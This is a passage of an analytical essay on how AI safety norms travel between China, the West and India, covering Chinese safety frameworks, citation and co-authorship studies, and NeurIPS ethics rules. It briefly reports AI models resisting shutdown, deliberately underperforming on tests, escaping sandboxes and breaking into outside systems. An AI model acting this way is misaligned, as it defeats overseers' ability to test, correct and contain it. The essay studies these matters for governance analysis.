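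| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence; makes preventing loss of control a principle |
| November 2025 | CAICT report | Very severe but unlikely soon; medium-to-low priority |
| May 2026 | Joint guidelines on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk; users keep the final decision |
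| July 2026 | Speech by Xi Jinping | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Models have already refused shutdown; self-improving AI may outrun human control |

CAICT ranked risks by how severe and likely they were and how mature the technology was. It gave the highest priority to severe, likely risks that already occurred in current systems. It ranked loss of control below leaks from chatbots, which were less harmful but more likely. CAICT still asked for long-term monitoring of loss of control and technical preparation for it.

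By September 2026, TC260 was treating part of the same danger as a fault that models already had. Framework 3.0 describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no company. The last case resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Under CAICT's method, a danger with actual incidents would deserve higher priority than one still hypothetical.

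Framework 2.0 made preventing loss of control a principle two months before CAICT gave it a medium-to-low priority, so the documents don't show a steady rise up China's list. Some of the apparent change may be a difference between two parts of the government, because CAICT belongs to the industry ministry while TC260 works under the internet regulator, the CAC, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. Framework 3.0 also grades risks by setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, so its treatment of loss of control doesn't translate directly into a place on CAICT's list.

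The CAC's own warnings in early September about loss of control, which Concordia AI reported, are better evidence of a change. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, Chinese policymakers had until then concentrated on more immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety, but the hacking ability of the newest models changed their view.

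This looks like localisation. TC260 describes agents that attack a computer system on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. It puts them in the cybersecurity part of its framework, a subject where it has long experience and authority. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar in Beijing, has similarly tied the foreign worry to a Chinese institution. He cited leading AI scientists' warnings about superintelligence and argued for a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend dangerous projects.

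But the content of Chinese safety concerns has come closer to the American version. American safety researchers also look for resistance to shutdown, hidden abilities and escapes from test environments. Localisation explains the place of these concerns in Chinese policy better than their content.

Much of this so far exists only in declarations. Framework 3.0 is not mandatory, though a Chinese law professor interviewed for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state media outlet 央广网, an official from a CAC technical centre named contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails as the areas that most needed better testing, but didn't mention loss of control.

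Contacts close to the regulators gave Graylin, Triolo and colleagues a similar account, published in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a set of observations from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The contacts said that, in practice, safety meant security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from labs' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. At the conference, a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". These were private conversations with unnamed people, two months before Framework 3.0 came out.

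Beijing has also refused one foreign proposal outright. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier AI worldwide, with China's cooperation. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes an analyst who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms. As with Thailand's proposal to ASEAN, the obstacle was a belief about sovereignty. Officials could accept that humans must control AI and still reject a limit they thought would benefit a rival.

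### Britain, the United States and India

Western governments have reshaped safety too. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. However, the institute kept working on loss of control. It was testing Kimi K3 in August 2026 when the model bypassed the sandbox meant to contain it.

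Four months after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with excessive regulation. CAISI still studies cyber and biological risks. It also measures political censorship in Chinese models, so an answer that would help a model pass China's required test can count against it in CAISI's evaluation.

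India has kept "safety" in the name of its institute but puts development and fairness first. Its national guidelines of November 2025 include the principle of "innovation over restraint" alongside fairness and equity. India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit, whereas Britain's summit at Bletchley Park had "safety" in its title. The questions about caste and payment fraud in the Indian tests described earlier reflect the same priorities. China's counterpart to the Western institutes is also a "Safety & Development" association.

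Many other governments seem to agree with this order. The United Nations held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that, of the more than 1,500 submissions, most from non-government groups put safety first, while governments prioritized building their own capacity. Singapore is a partial exception. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has sections on assessing loss-of-control risk and on AI's wider effects.

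### Emptied or rooted

People who study this reshaping disagree about whether it is good for the norm. Colville's evidence suggests it can leave a norm without substance. If "red-teaming" comes to mean checking what a chatbot will say about Taiwan, a company can do it diligently for years without learning whether its model would deceive a tester. The word may even do harm, because foreigners who hear it assume someone is looking for such dangers.

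Acharya's work supports a more hopeful judgement. Southeast Asian governments would not have joined a copy of the European security process, but they joined a weaker version that they controlled, and they kept attending. Similarly, the CAC might never have taken up loss of control if it had remained an idea from California. Once officials saw it as a cybersecurity problem, they had the staff, budgets and legal powers to deal with it.

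Political questions in a safety test are consistent with both judgements, so finding more of them won't show which is right. It is more useful to check whether the tests still cover the original concern as well. CAICT's benchmark is a discouraging example. In April 2024 it tested for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but a year later Ding found that an update reported only results on hallucination. CAICT widened the benchmark again in 2026, at least in its stated scope. The trend in research is the opposite. Concordia AI finds that Chinese evaluations, which had concentrated on toxicity, bias and forbidden content, increasingly cover power-seeking and chemical and biological misuse.

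Another sign is whether people who break the norm are criticised or make excuses. After Kimi K3 bypassed the British sandbox, for example, Chinese researchers might have criticised Moonshot for weak safeguards, or Moonshot might have explained what it would change. Complaints from colleagues in Beijing would be stronger evidence than another framework, particularly because TC260 publishes its frameworks in both Chinese and English and so may be writing partly for foreigners.

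The meaning of a term can also change after it has settled, so a norm that appears to have little content one year may gain some later. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), the Chinese government's term for "AGI" could safely be read as general-purpose AI in 2017. The latest Five-Year Plan uses the same term for something distinct from general-purpose models, which is closer to the Silicon Valley meaning.

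### What moves outward from China

China promotes its own norms as well as reshaping other people's. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. Xi also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. The main idea behind both is that responsible AI powers share access and skills with poorer countries. Many of those countries already wanted this, so China may be expressing the norm more than exporting it.

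Open weights are a second candidate, since Xi presents openness as a public good. Some foreigners have practical reasons to agree. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work. But labs seem to release their weights mainly for commercial reasons, and Graylin and colleagues note reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting its best models. The expectation of openness would have trouble spreading if China itself dropped it.

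HRIC worries most about censorship, and fears that China's growing role could make political conformity a normal part of AI safety. A start-up in Jakarta that builds on a Chinese model may pass on the model's silence about Tiananmen Square without approving of it or even knowing about it. In that case, the behaviour has spread without the norm. The norm would also have spread if Indonesia began requiring its own political test before launch and people there came to think less of companies that skipped it. Indonesia is a member of WAICO, but joining is not evidence that this has happened.

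### The same words, different questions

If local actors reshape norms, safety teams in China, Britain and India should share most of their vocabulary and many of their methods but test for different things. If someone removed the names from the teams' test questions and translated them into one language, a reader should still be able to sort them by country fairly well, because the questions would cover local concerns such as national unity, biological weapons or caste. Knowing where the researchers had trained should help little, since those who returned from abroad would write for local concerns too.

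CAICT found part of this pattern when it compared Chinese and foreign benchmarks. Their testing methods overlapped, but the foreign benchmarks concentrated on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while the Chinese ones concentrated on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

Law alone could produce the same difference, however, because Chinese companies have to pass a test that officials designed. University benchmarks can help separate the two explanations, since regulators don't require most of them. If localisation explains the difference, academics should still choose local subjects. If their questions come to resemble those at Berkeley while companies' questions stay tied to the official list, legal duty is the better explanation. And if China's required test comes to cover shutdown and deception in much the same way as American evaluations, localisation will have been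 more a delay than a lasting difference.

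## Whether safety research crosses borders in print

The four views disagree about whether knowledge keeps flowing when personal contact declines, which can be checked using co-authorship and citations in published papers. People who write a paper together have usually talked, swapped drafts and corrected each other's mistakes, so co-authorship is a rough measure of contact. A citation requires no contact and shows only that an author knew of someone else's work. If norms travel with people, losing foreign co-authors should slow the spread of those norms. If open papers are enough, the loss should do little harm as long as researchers keep citing foreign work.

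Citations can't fully settle the matter, though. Under both views, home-trained researchers would cite the same red-teaming papers as everyone else, so frequent citations across a border are consistent with either. Few such citations would be more informative, since that would mean researchers weren't using the papers that supposedly make contact unnecessary.

### More joint papers, further below expectation

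*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, taken from OpenAlex, the same catalogue that supplied the career records of DeepSeek's authors. A simple count of joint papers would have been misleading because big countries publish more. In 2021, for example, Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France, about 5% of Italy's international collaborations, while Tunisia wrote 52 with France, nearly 15% of Tunisia's.

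So for each year Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks. Each country kept, on average, its number of partner countries and its total of joint papers, but chance decided who worked with whom. The average over the 500 networks gives an expected number of joint papers for every pair of countries. The z-score measures how far the actual number is from the expected one, in units of the random networks' usual spread (their standard deviation):

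z = (actual number − expected number) ÷ spread

Suppose American and Chinese researchers write 95 papers together in one year, when the random networks average 100 with a spread of 10. The z-score is (95 − 100) ÷ 10 = −0.5, which is well within chance. Some years later they write 800, when the random networks average 1,000 with a spread of 40. The z-score is now (800 − 1,000) ÷ 40 = −5. The two countries write more than eight times as many papers together, but their total is much further below what chance would predict.

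Since 2008, China and the United States have co-written more AI papers and cited each other's work more than any other pair of countries, and both totals kept rising. The totals expected under a random baseline rose faster, so the z-scores for both co-authorship and citation fell. Two alternative versions of the baseline gave the same result.

Some of the fall probably reflects the growth of the field, because the same percentage gap gives a z-score further from zero when there are more papers. If the two countries in the example had written 950 papers in the later year, they would still have been 5% short, but the z-score would have fallen from −0.5 to −1.25.

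Politics also explains only part of the drift, which began in the 2000s, long before the China Initiative and the visa restrictions. The most productive countries of the European Union have also drifted apart from one another, while moving closer to their smaller neighbours. Perhaps large research communities find enough partners at home, though size can't explain everything either, since Britain and Germany have moved closer to the United States.

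This result supports the view that norms travel with people, but less strongly than it first seems to. Collins's laser builders needed only some visits and telephone calls, so a skill can cross a border if there is enough total contact, and the total number of American–Chinese papers was still growing in 2021. But the typical Chinese researcher may have had less foreign contact than before, because the number of researchers in China grew so much. The z-scores can't show whether that happened, because they take each country's total of international papers as given. If every Chinese team halved its foreign work, the expected numbers would fall too.

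### Countries close to both

Gallo and colleagues also tracked how the 30 most productive countries moved relative to the United States and China between 2000 and 2021. The table shows the countries they name.

| Direction of movement | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Closer to the US, away from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the US | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |
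| Closer to China, away from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

These are trends, not current positions. India has moved sharply away from the United States but still writes more papers with it than would be expected by chance. In the last five years of the data, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries, while China had them with only 17, mostly neighbours or old allies. Some placements are also uncertain. Under one version of the baseline, Australia moves closer to both the United States and China.

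Countries close to both China and the United States may matter most for spreading safety norms. A researcher in Shanghai who has never worked with an American may have worked with someone in Toronto or Tokyo who has, and Collins found that one informed contact could be enough. But the data cover AI as a whole, and French and Chinese researchers who write a paper together on image compression are unlikely to teach each other anything about red-teaming. The data also end in 2021, before the term "red-teaming" became common in AI.

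### Distance hinders writing together more than reading

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, studied all the sciences. They used 39.35 million journal articles from 2000 to 2022, linked to 3,794 cities in 95 countries. Their model of co-authorship resembles the law of gravity:

expected joint papers = constant × (output × appeal of city 1) × (output × appeal of city 2) × country factor ÷ distance^β

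Appeal is a city's general tendency to attract collaborators, and the country factor measures how much researchers in two countries favour or avoid one another. The exponent β sets how quickly joint work falls off with distance. For international co-authorship, the average β rose from 0.37 in 2000, when a tenfold increase in distance cut joint papers by 57%, to 0.48 in 2022, when it cut them by about two-thirds. For citations, β was never above about 0.02, so the same increase cut them by less than 5%.

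Video calls and cheap flights haven't made it easier to work with people far away, but readers hardly care where an author lives. This difference supports the view that open papers are enough, at least for learning about research.

Researchers do seem to care about an author's country when they choose what to cite. Before making any adjustments, Wu and colleagues found that two cities in different countries were clearly less likely to cite each other at all the farther apart they were. Most of that effect disappeared once the team adjusted for each city's output and each country's preferences. A small β for citations therefore means that distance has little effect, though borders may still matter.

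Wu and colleagues also followed 8,179 scholars who had moved to another country once, and matched them with similar scholars who had not moved. The movers soon wrote mostly with people in their new country, and their joint work with the old one dropped sharply before levelling off. This fits the view that people carry norms across borders, since moving creates much new contact. But China was the second most common destination, and many who moved there were probably returnees who had published their early papers abroad. If their foreign collaborations declined as quickly as other movers' did, any norms they brought home were mainly ones they had learned before returning.

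The movers' citations changed much less. That seems to favour the view that knowledge spreads through open papers, because a scholar's standing in the literature didn't depend on having colleagues nearby. However, most of these appear to be citations that the movers received, which show who read their work rather than what they read. The study also required at least five years of publications before the move, so it leaves out most people who went abroad for a doctorate. We still don't know whether a Chinese student who spends five years at Berkeley reads different papers after returning home.

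### Who cites whom

Chinese scientists cite American work far more readily than Americans cite theirs. After adjusting for output, Wu and colleagues found that researchers in the United States had almost no tendency to cite Chinese papers. Ideas also moved from the United States to China in Duff's study of Chinese coverage of American essays. This pattern helps norms that began in America spread to China, because the people who would have to learn them are reading American work. It is less helpful for anything American labs could learn from China, such as DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking.

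An older study of AI alone complicates this. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao and Gu, 2022) mapped citations at the NeurIPS conference and found that Chinese institutions cited too little American and European work, and American and European institutions cited too little Chinese work. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding if Chinese researchers cite American papers more readily than French or Brazilian ones, but less readily than Chinese ones. Zhao and Gu's study is more relevant here, since AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences and Wu and colleagues counted only journal articles. If Chinese authors at NeurIPS do neglect American work, open publication isn't achieving everything its advocates expect.

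*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) reports a similar imbalance. Chinese AI papers got half or fewer of their citations from abroad, while American papers got more than half. The number of papers each country published doesn't fully explain this, because the United States had published only 14% more than China. But each country still supplied a sizeable share of the other's citations, which suggests that the two literatures aren't closed to each other.

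### Counting safety papers

None of these studies covers safety research separately. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts safety papers by country. The table covers 2019 to 2024, and a paper counts toward a country if at least one author worked there. The last column appears to cover the most-cited tenth of papers from each year.

| Country | Safety papers | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per paper | Papers in the most-cited tenth |
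| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 |
| Britain | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 |

Average citation counts understate the influence of Chinese safety research. About 13.5% of Chinese papers are in the most-cited tenth, almost the same as the American 13.9%. The American average is higher largely because papers in the top group are cited 235 times each if they are American, compared with 172 if they are Chinese. However, many citations of Chinese papers may come from other Chinese researchers, as they do in AI generally.

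India's annual output grew almost sixteenfold, so most of its papers are recent and have had little time to be cited, which partly explains its average of 13. Singapore isn't in the top ten for total papers but has 165 in the most-cited group, more than India.

These counts cover far more than alignment and red-teaming. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine-learning model selects the papers using a very broad definition of safety and sometimes includes papers by mistake. That breadth is reflected in the list of leading companies, which includes the German engineering firm Robert Bosch but not OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

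Comparing editions of the data is also risky. For 2018 to 2023, ETO found about 45,000 safety papers, 30% of them, or roughly 13,500, with an American author. Its newer count has only 11,829 American papers for 2019 to 2024, although American output was growing. ETO must have changed its method or its data in between, so the drop in the American share from 30% to 21% doesn't show that the United States is producing a smaller share of the research.

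Both editions leave out papers without an English title and abstract, which understates how much safety research China produces. The omission may also make Chinese research look more international than it is, because researchers who write in English are presumably the most interested in foreign readers.

Co-authorship in safety research looks much like co-authorship in AI as a whole, with China as American researchers' main foreign partner. Bucknall and colleagues show this in a chart that stops in 2022 and counts a paper with British and Chinese co-authors once for each country. A country can be the largest foreign partner and still collaborate less than expected, as Gallo and colleagues' results show.

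Research on bias is even more concentrated. *Whose fairness?* (2026) finds American authors on 389 papers about bias in AI, compared with 79 for Britain and 60 for China, with most international collaboration among a few Western countries. China's share of contributions to general fairness research is 1.5%. Discrimination is one of the five categories in China's required pre-launch test, so we might expect more Chinese papers on it if legal duties determined what researchers study. Companies may do that work without publishing it, or publish it in Chinese, but the requirement hasn't led to much international literature. Another possible explanation is that researchers choose subjects that matter more to them locally, as the view that norms are reshaped on arrival predicts.

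### Chinese papers on frontier safety

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) uses a narrower count, which includes only research on frontier models to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It defines frontier models as mainly large general-purpose models and AI for scientific research. The count averaged six papers a month for the seven months from April 2023, then nearly 15 a month for the next six. ETO's much higher average of 94 Chinese safety papers a month for 2019 to 2024 reflects its broader definition.

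Concordia AI published its latest full report in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the report counted around 36 Chinese AI safety papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Monthly counts are noisy because researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines, but 57 is more than nine times the 2023 monthly average. In *Nathan Goes to China*, a set of podcast notes from The Cognitive Revolution, the host estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. If that rough estimate is about right, they produce at most a few times as many as China.

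Of the 28 key research groups in the 2026 report, 20 are at universities. Chinese law requires companies that launch public services to run safety tests, but it doesn't require academics to publish safety research, so it is a poor explanation for most of this growth. Open papers are a better explanation, because they let a university group take up a subject without a foreign partner or a product to launch. Career incentives may matter as well, since academics benefit from moving into a fast-growing field where papers attract citations.

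The papers' subjects suggest that Chinese researchers both borrow safety ideas from abroad and reshape them. Researchers at Tianjin University built OpenEval, a test for power-seeking and self-awareness, both familiar concerns in American alignment research. Shanghai AI Lab, which co-authored about a tenth of the papers in the 2026 report, had earlier published FLAMES, a benchmark that combines standard questions about harmlessness with Chinese values such as harmony.

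This work can't all be credited to home-trained researchers. Concordia AI identifies key groups by the last two or three authors on each paper, usually the senior ones, and doesn't sort them by where they trained. Its 2024 list of 11 groups included a Microsoft laboratory in China and a ByteDance team whose safety research came from staff in the United States. A rising count could therefore reflect returnees, foreign companies or home-trained professors, and each would support a different view.

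### The missing study of alignment citations

Nobody appears to have published a country-by-country study of who cites whom in alignment research. The nearest match is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which maps co-authorship among 4,564 researchers to study the divide between safety and ethics. It uses co-authorship rather than citations, on the grounds that working together shows fuller engagement with another person's research. It excludes everyone with only one paper, about 78% of the authors, to make the network dense enough to analyse. A comparison of countries that did the same would lose many newcomers in China and India, where most of the growth is recent.

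Without such a study, there are only scattered examples. The Cognitive Revolution's host, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, describes Chinese papers that closely parallel Western ones on deception, self-replication and faking good behaviour in tests. One of them cites a Western research agenda in its opening paragraph. At the launch of a safety centre at Tsinghua University, speakers' slides credited earlier work by Apollo Research, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute. A large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that compiles a daily report on American safety debates. The host found little comparable Western attention to Chinese safety work, which matches the lopsided citations that Wu and colleagues measured.

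Another example may not involve borrowing. A Chinese team presented a way to confine dangerous knowledge to certain parts of a model, so that developers could switch those parts off. The American firm AE Studio had published a similar idea with Anthropic. The host thought the Chinese team had arrived at it independently, which would support the view that researchers develop similar remedies because their models are similar. But an earlier version of the American technique had been public since October 2024, so the team could easily have read it. The team's reference list might show whether they knew of it, but the podcast's producers could not find a published version of the work.

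A citation would still be weak evidence of practice, because an author can mention HarmBench without running it. Citations also miss engineers who run it regularly but don't write papers. A more useful study would record where alignment researchers trained and compare which foreign tests they used in their experiments. It would still miss people who don't publish, who often include those deciding whether a model is ready for release.

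## Conferences and expert meetings

Researchers can cite foreign safety work without contacting the people who wrote it, but when they submit a paper to an international conference, the organisers set conditions and can reject it. Most of this process happens online, between people who may never learn each other's names. Whether researchers also need to meet is less clear. Meeting became harder in 2026, when American sanctions rules led Chinese scientific bodies to call for a boycott of NeurIPS.

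### How NeurIPS sets rules for every author

NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics in April 2023 after several years of work (NeurIPS, 2023). It applies to authors, reviewers and organisers, and covers harm during the research and a paper's wider effects on society and the environment. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) calls the code a "minimal standard".

Authors mostly encounter the code through a required checklist of yes-or-no questions on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. NeurIPS rejects any paper without the checklist before reviewers see it. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models that carry a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason.

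At NeurIPS, any technical reviewer can flag an ethical problem in a paper, as can the area chair who oversees the reviewers. NeurIPS then adds ethics reviewers to the paper's committee. They decide whether the concern is valid, look for others, and judge whether the authors have done enough about the risk, though the authors don't have to eliminate it. They can also suggest further precautions. The organisers of the 2022 review wrote that it was "not designed to be punitive or exclusionary".

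Suppose a doctoral student in Hangzhou who has never been abroad submits a paper on a new jailbreak, with working code. A reviewer in Toronto flags it, and an ethics reviewer in Berlin suggests warning the affected companies before the code goes online. Without travelling, the student has learned about coordinated disclosure from people who expect it of colleagues wherever they trained, and has a practical reason to comply.

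All of the more than 2,000 papers led from China in 2025 should have included the checklist. The main conferences on language technology use a similar one, which ACL Rolling Review, their shared reviewing system, describes as largely based on the NeurIPS version. A researcher trained at home who wants an international career can hardly avoid the questions on these checklists.

Conference rules cover papers, but most of the norms in dispute concern products. A company can release a model without submitting anything to NeurIPS, and no conference can require it to red-team the model first.

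### Do the rules change behaviour?

Reviewers flagged 474 papers for ethical concerns in 2022, or 4.37% of submissions, and 502 in 2023, or 3.77%, according to NeurIPS. The organisers were pleased that fewer papers about datasets and benchmarks raised concerns even though such submissions had more than doubled. Authors may have become more careful, or reviewers, with about 2,500 more papers to get through, may have been less watchful. Counts of flags are also noisy because reviewers disagree about what qualifies as an ethical problem. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* says that a substantial number of papers are wrongly flagged only because a section is missing or the checklist is incomplete.

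An experiment at the 2024 conference gives more direct evidence. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes an AI tool that checked authors' checklist answers and suggested improvements before they submitted. Volunteers tried it on 234 papers, and about 70% of those who answered a survey said they would revise the paper or the checklist. The volunteers were presumably more conscientious than most authors. The experiment also showed that made-up justifications could fool the tool, and a busy human reviewer might miss them too.

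Some authors ignore basic standards. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that many papers accepted in 2025 cited works that don't exist, a sign that an AI system had invented them. Submissions had grown from under 9,500 to over 21,500 in five years, which probably made checking harder.

Authors at another conference did respond to a rule that cost them money and was easy for organisers to check. In 2026 IJCAI, a broad AI conference, let authors submit a paper free if none of them had another paper under review there. When an author appeared on several, each paper after the first cost $100. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a review of the event by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, reports that papers whose authors had submitted nothing else rose from 25% to 40% of the total. In earlier years some researchers had eight or more papers accepted, but in 2026 no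 corresponding author had more than four. Checking whether an author thought seriously about misuse is harder than counting submissions, which organisers can do automatically.

None of these figures separates authors by country or training, so they don't show whether authors who trained in their home country take the ethics questions more or less seriously than others do.

### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

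The American foundation that runs NeurIPS has to obey US sanctions law. On 23 March 2026 it published a handbook stating that it couldn't provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions. This was the first time the conference had explicitly tied submissions to sanctions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a government search tool that covers several kinds of restriction, so the ban seemed to include Huawei, SenseTime and other Chinese companies.

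On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional body, urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or review for it. Two researchers at Tencent declined senior roles. Researchers outside China also protested. Jiang Nan, a professor at the University of Illinois, declined to review for the first time since 2020, and Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore also refused, calling the policy absurd and unfair.

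On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, accused the organisers of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", as The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports. According to its *Statement* (2026), CAST stopped paying for scholars to attend and barred applicants for its projects from listing that year's NeurIPS papers among their main achievements. It would still recognise a paper's academic influence if a Chinese scientific society had evaluated the paper fairly.

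NeurIPS reversed its policy the same day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, apologised, and replaced the link with one to a narrower list. The Wire China describes that list as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. CAST still kept its decision, and also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making those conferences more competitive.

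Both sides acted as though they shared a norm that scientific meetings should be open to everyone. CAST justified its boycott by appealing to openness and the ethics of the academic community, and the organisers apologised for appearing to breach the same principle. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such justifications as good evidence of a norm, and this one crosses borders.

The dispute could still weaken NeurIPS's influence over safety norms. Authors fill in its checklist because an accepted paper helps their careers. If Chinese institutions stop rewarding NeurIPS papers, their researchers will have less reason to accept the conference's conditions, and the ethics rules of Chinese conferences will matter more.

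### Who submitted, and who can attend

NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. The paper deadline was 6 May, less than six weeks after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit, because others might consider submitting "politically incorrect" and hold it against them later. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in several countries and had different interests. Nobody appears to have published a count of Chinese submissions or registrations.

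Chinese participation hasn't stopped, however. Researchers from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group are on the organising committee. Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is to give one of the 13 invited talks. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he is the first person to give such a talk on the main stage while working at a university or research institute in mainland China. He previously spent more than twenty years at Microsoft's research labs.

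Submissions to IJCAI also suggest that Chinese authors don't simply follow official signals. Universities use the CCF's conference rankings in promotion decisions. The CCF had downgraded IJCAI from its top category to its second, but Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total. A downgrade is milder than a boycott, though, and some authors may have submitted before they knew about the downgrade. Chinese papers at NeurIPS seem more likely to fall noticeably than to collapse.

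The comparison figures come from NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR, another leading AI conference, which met in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026 with papers submitted before the dispute. In *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found that China had overtaken every other region in accepted papers. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy's analysis of more than 5,000 ICLR papers.

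| Conference | What the share measures | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Authors, by where they work | 37% | 32% |
| ICLR 2026 | Papers at the top 50 institutions, with full credit to each institution | about 44% | about 32% |
| ICLR 2026 | Papers, with credit split between institutions | 28.1% | 28.3% |

China has a large lead at ICLR when every institution on a paper gets full credit, but no lead when the credit is split. A paper by researchers from Tsinghua, Peking University and Alibaba, for example, adds three to China's total under the first method and one under the second. The chart with the 44% figure went viral, but the split count is a better guide to how much research each country contributed. Comparing NeurIPS 2026 with either conference will require using the same method for both.

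These shares don't measure attendance. At IJCAI, held in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026, Chinese authors had 541 papers accepted, a little over half the total. But people from China made up only 26% of those registered, and 雷峰网's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants than the 669 on the list. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, said much of the shortfall arose because some visa officers at the consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applicants. Moving a conference out of the United States, as NeurIPS has done with its main site, therefore doesn't guarantee that Chinese researchers can attend.

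Missing a conference matters if people learn safety practice mainly by talking to those who do it. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops, smaller sessions where such conversations are most likely. The workshop on the safety and security of AI agents is in Sydney, and the one on the security of language models is in Paris, more than 16,000 kilometres away. A student who stays in Hangzhou can read the papers from both but can't ask a speaker in person which attacks failed.

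### Who goes to the small safety meetings

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two kinds of international cooperation: coordination, in which people agree on a view or a goal and then work separately, and collaboration, in which they do something together, as when the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested a model. Most expert meetings between China and the West produce coordination.

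The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023 and have since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Participants are mostly senior, and an engineer who runs safety tests at a Chinese lab is unlikely to attend. They have included Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and two scientists at Tsinghua, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Yao and Zhang both took their doctorates in the United States, so the dialogues partly connect people who already had foreign contacts.

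Senior scientists can still influence researchers who trained at home, because they supervise students, advise ministries and decide what their institutes study. A doctoral student may learn about the red lines from a supervisor who signed them. That would explain how the student came to share a concern, but nobody would learn how to test a model for self-copying from a joint statement.

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation whose newsletters track Chinese safety work, has run a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which can reach people outside invitation-only meetings. Any effect on companies is hard to see so far. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that labs gave little priority to loss of control.

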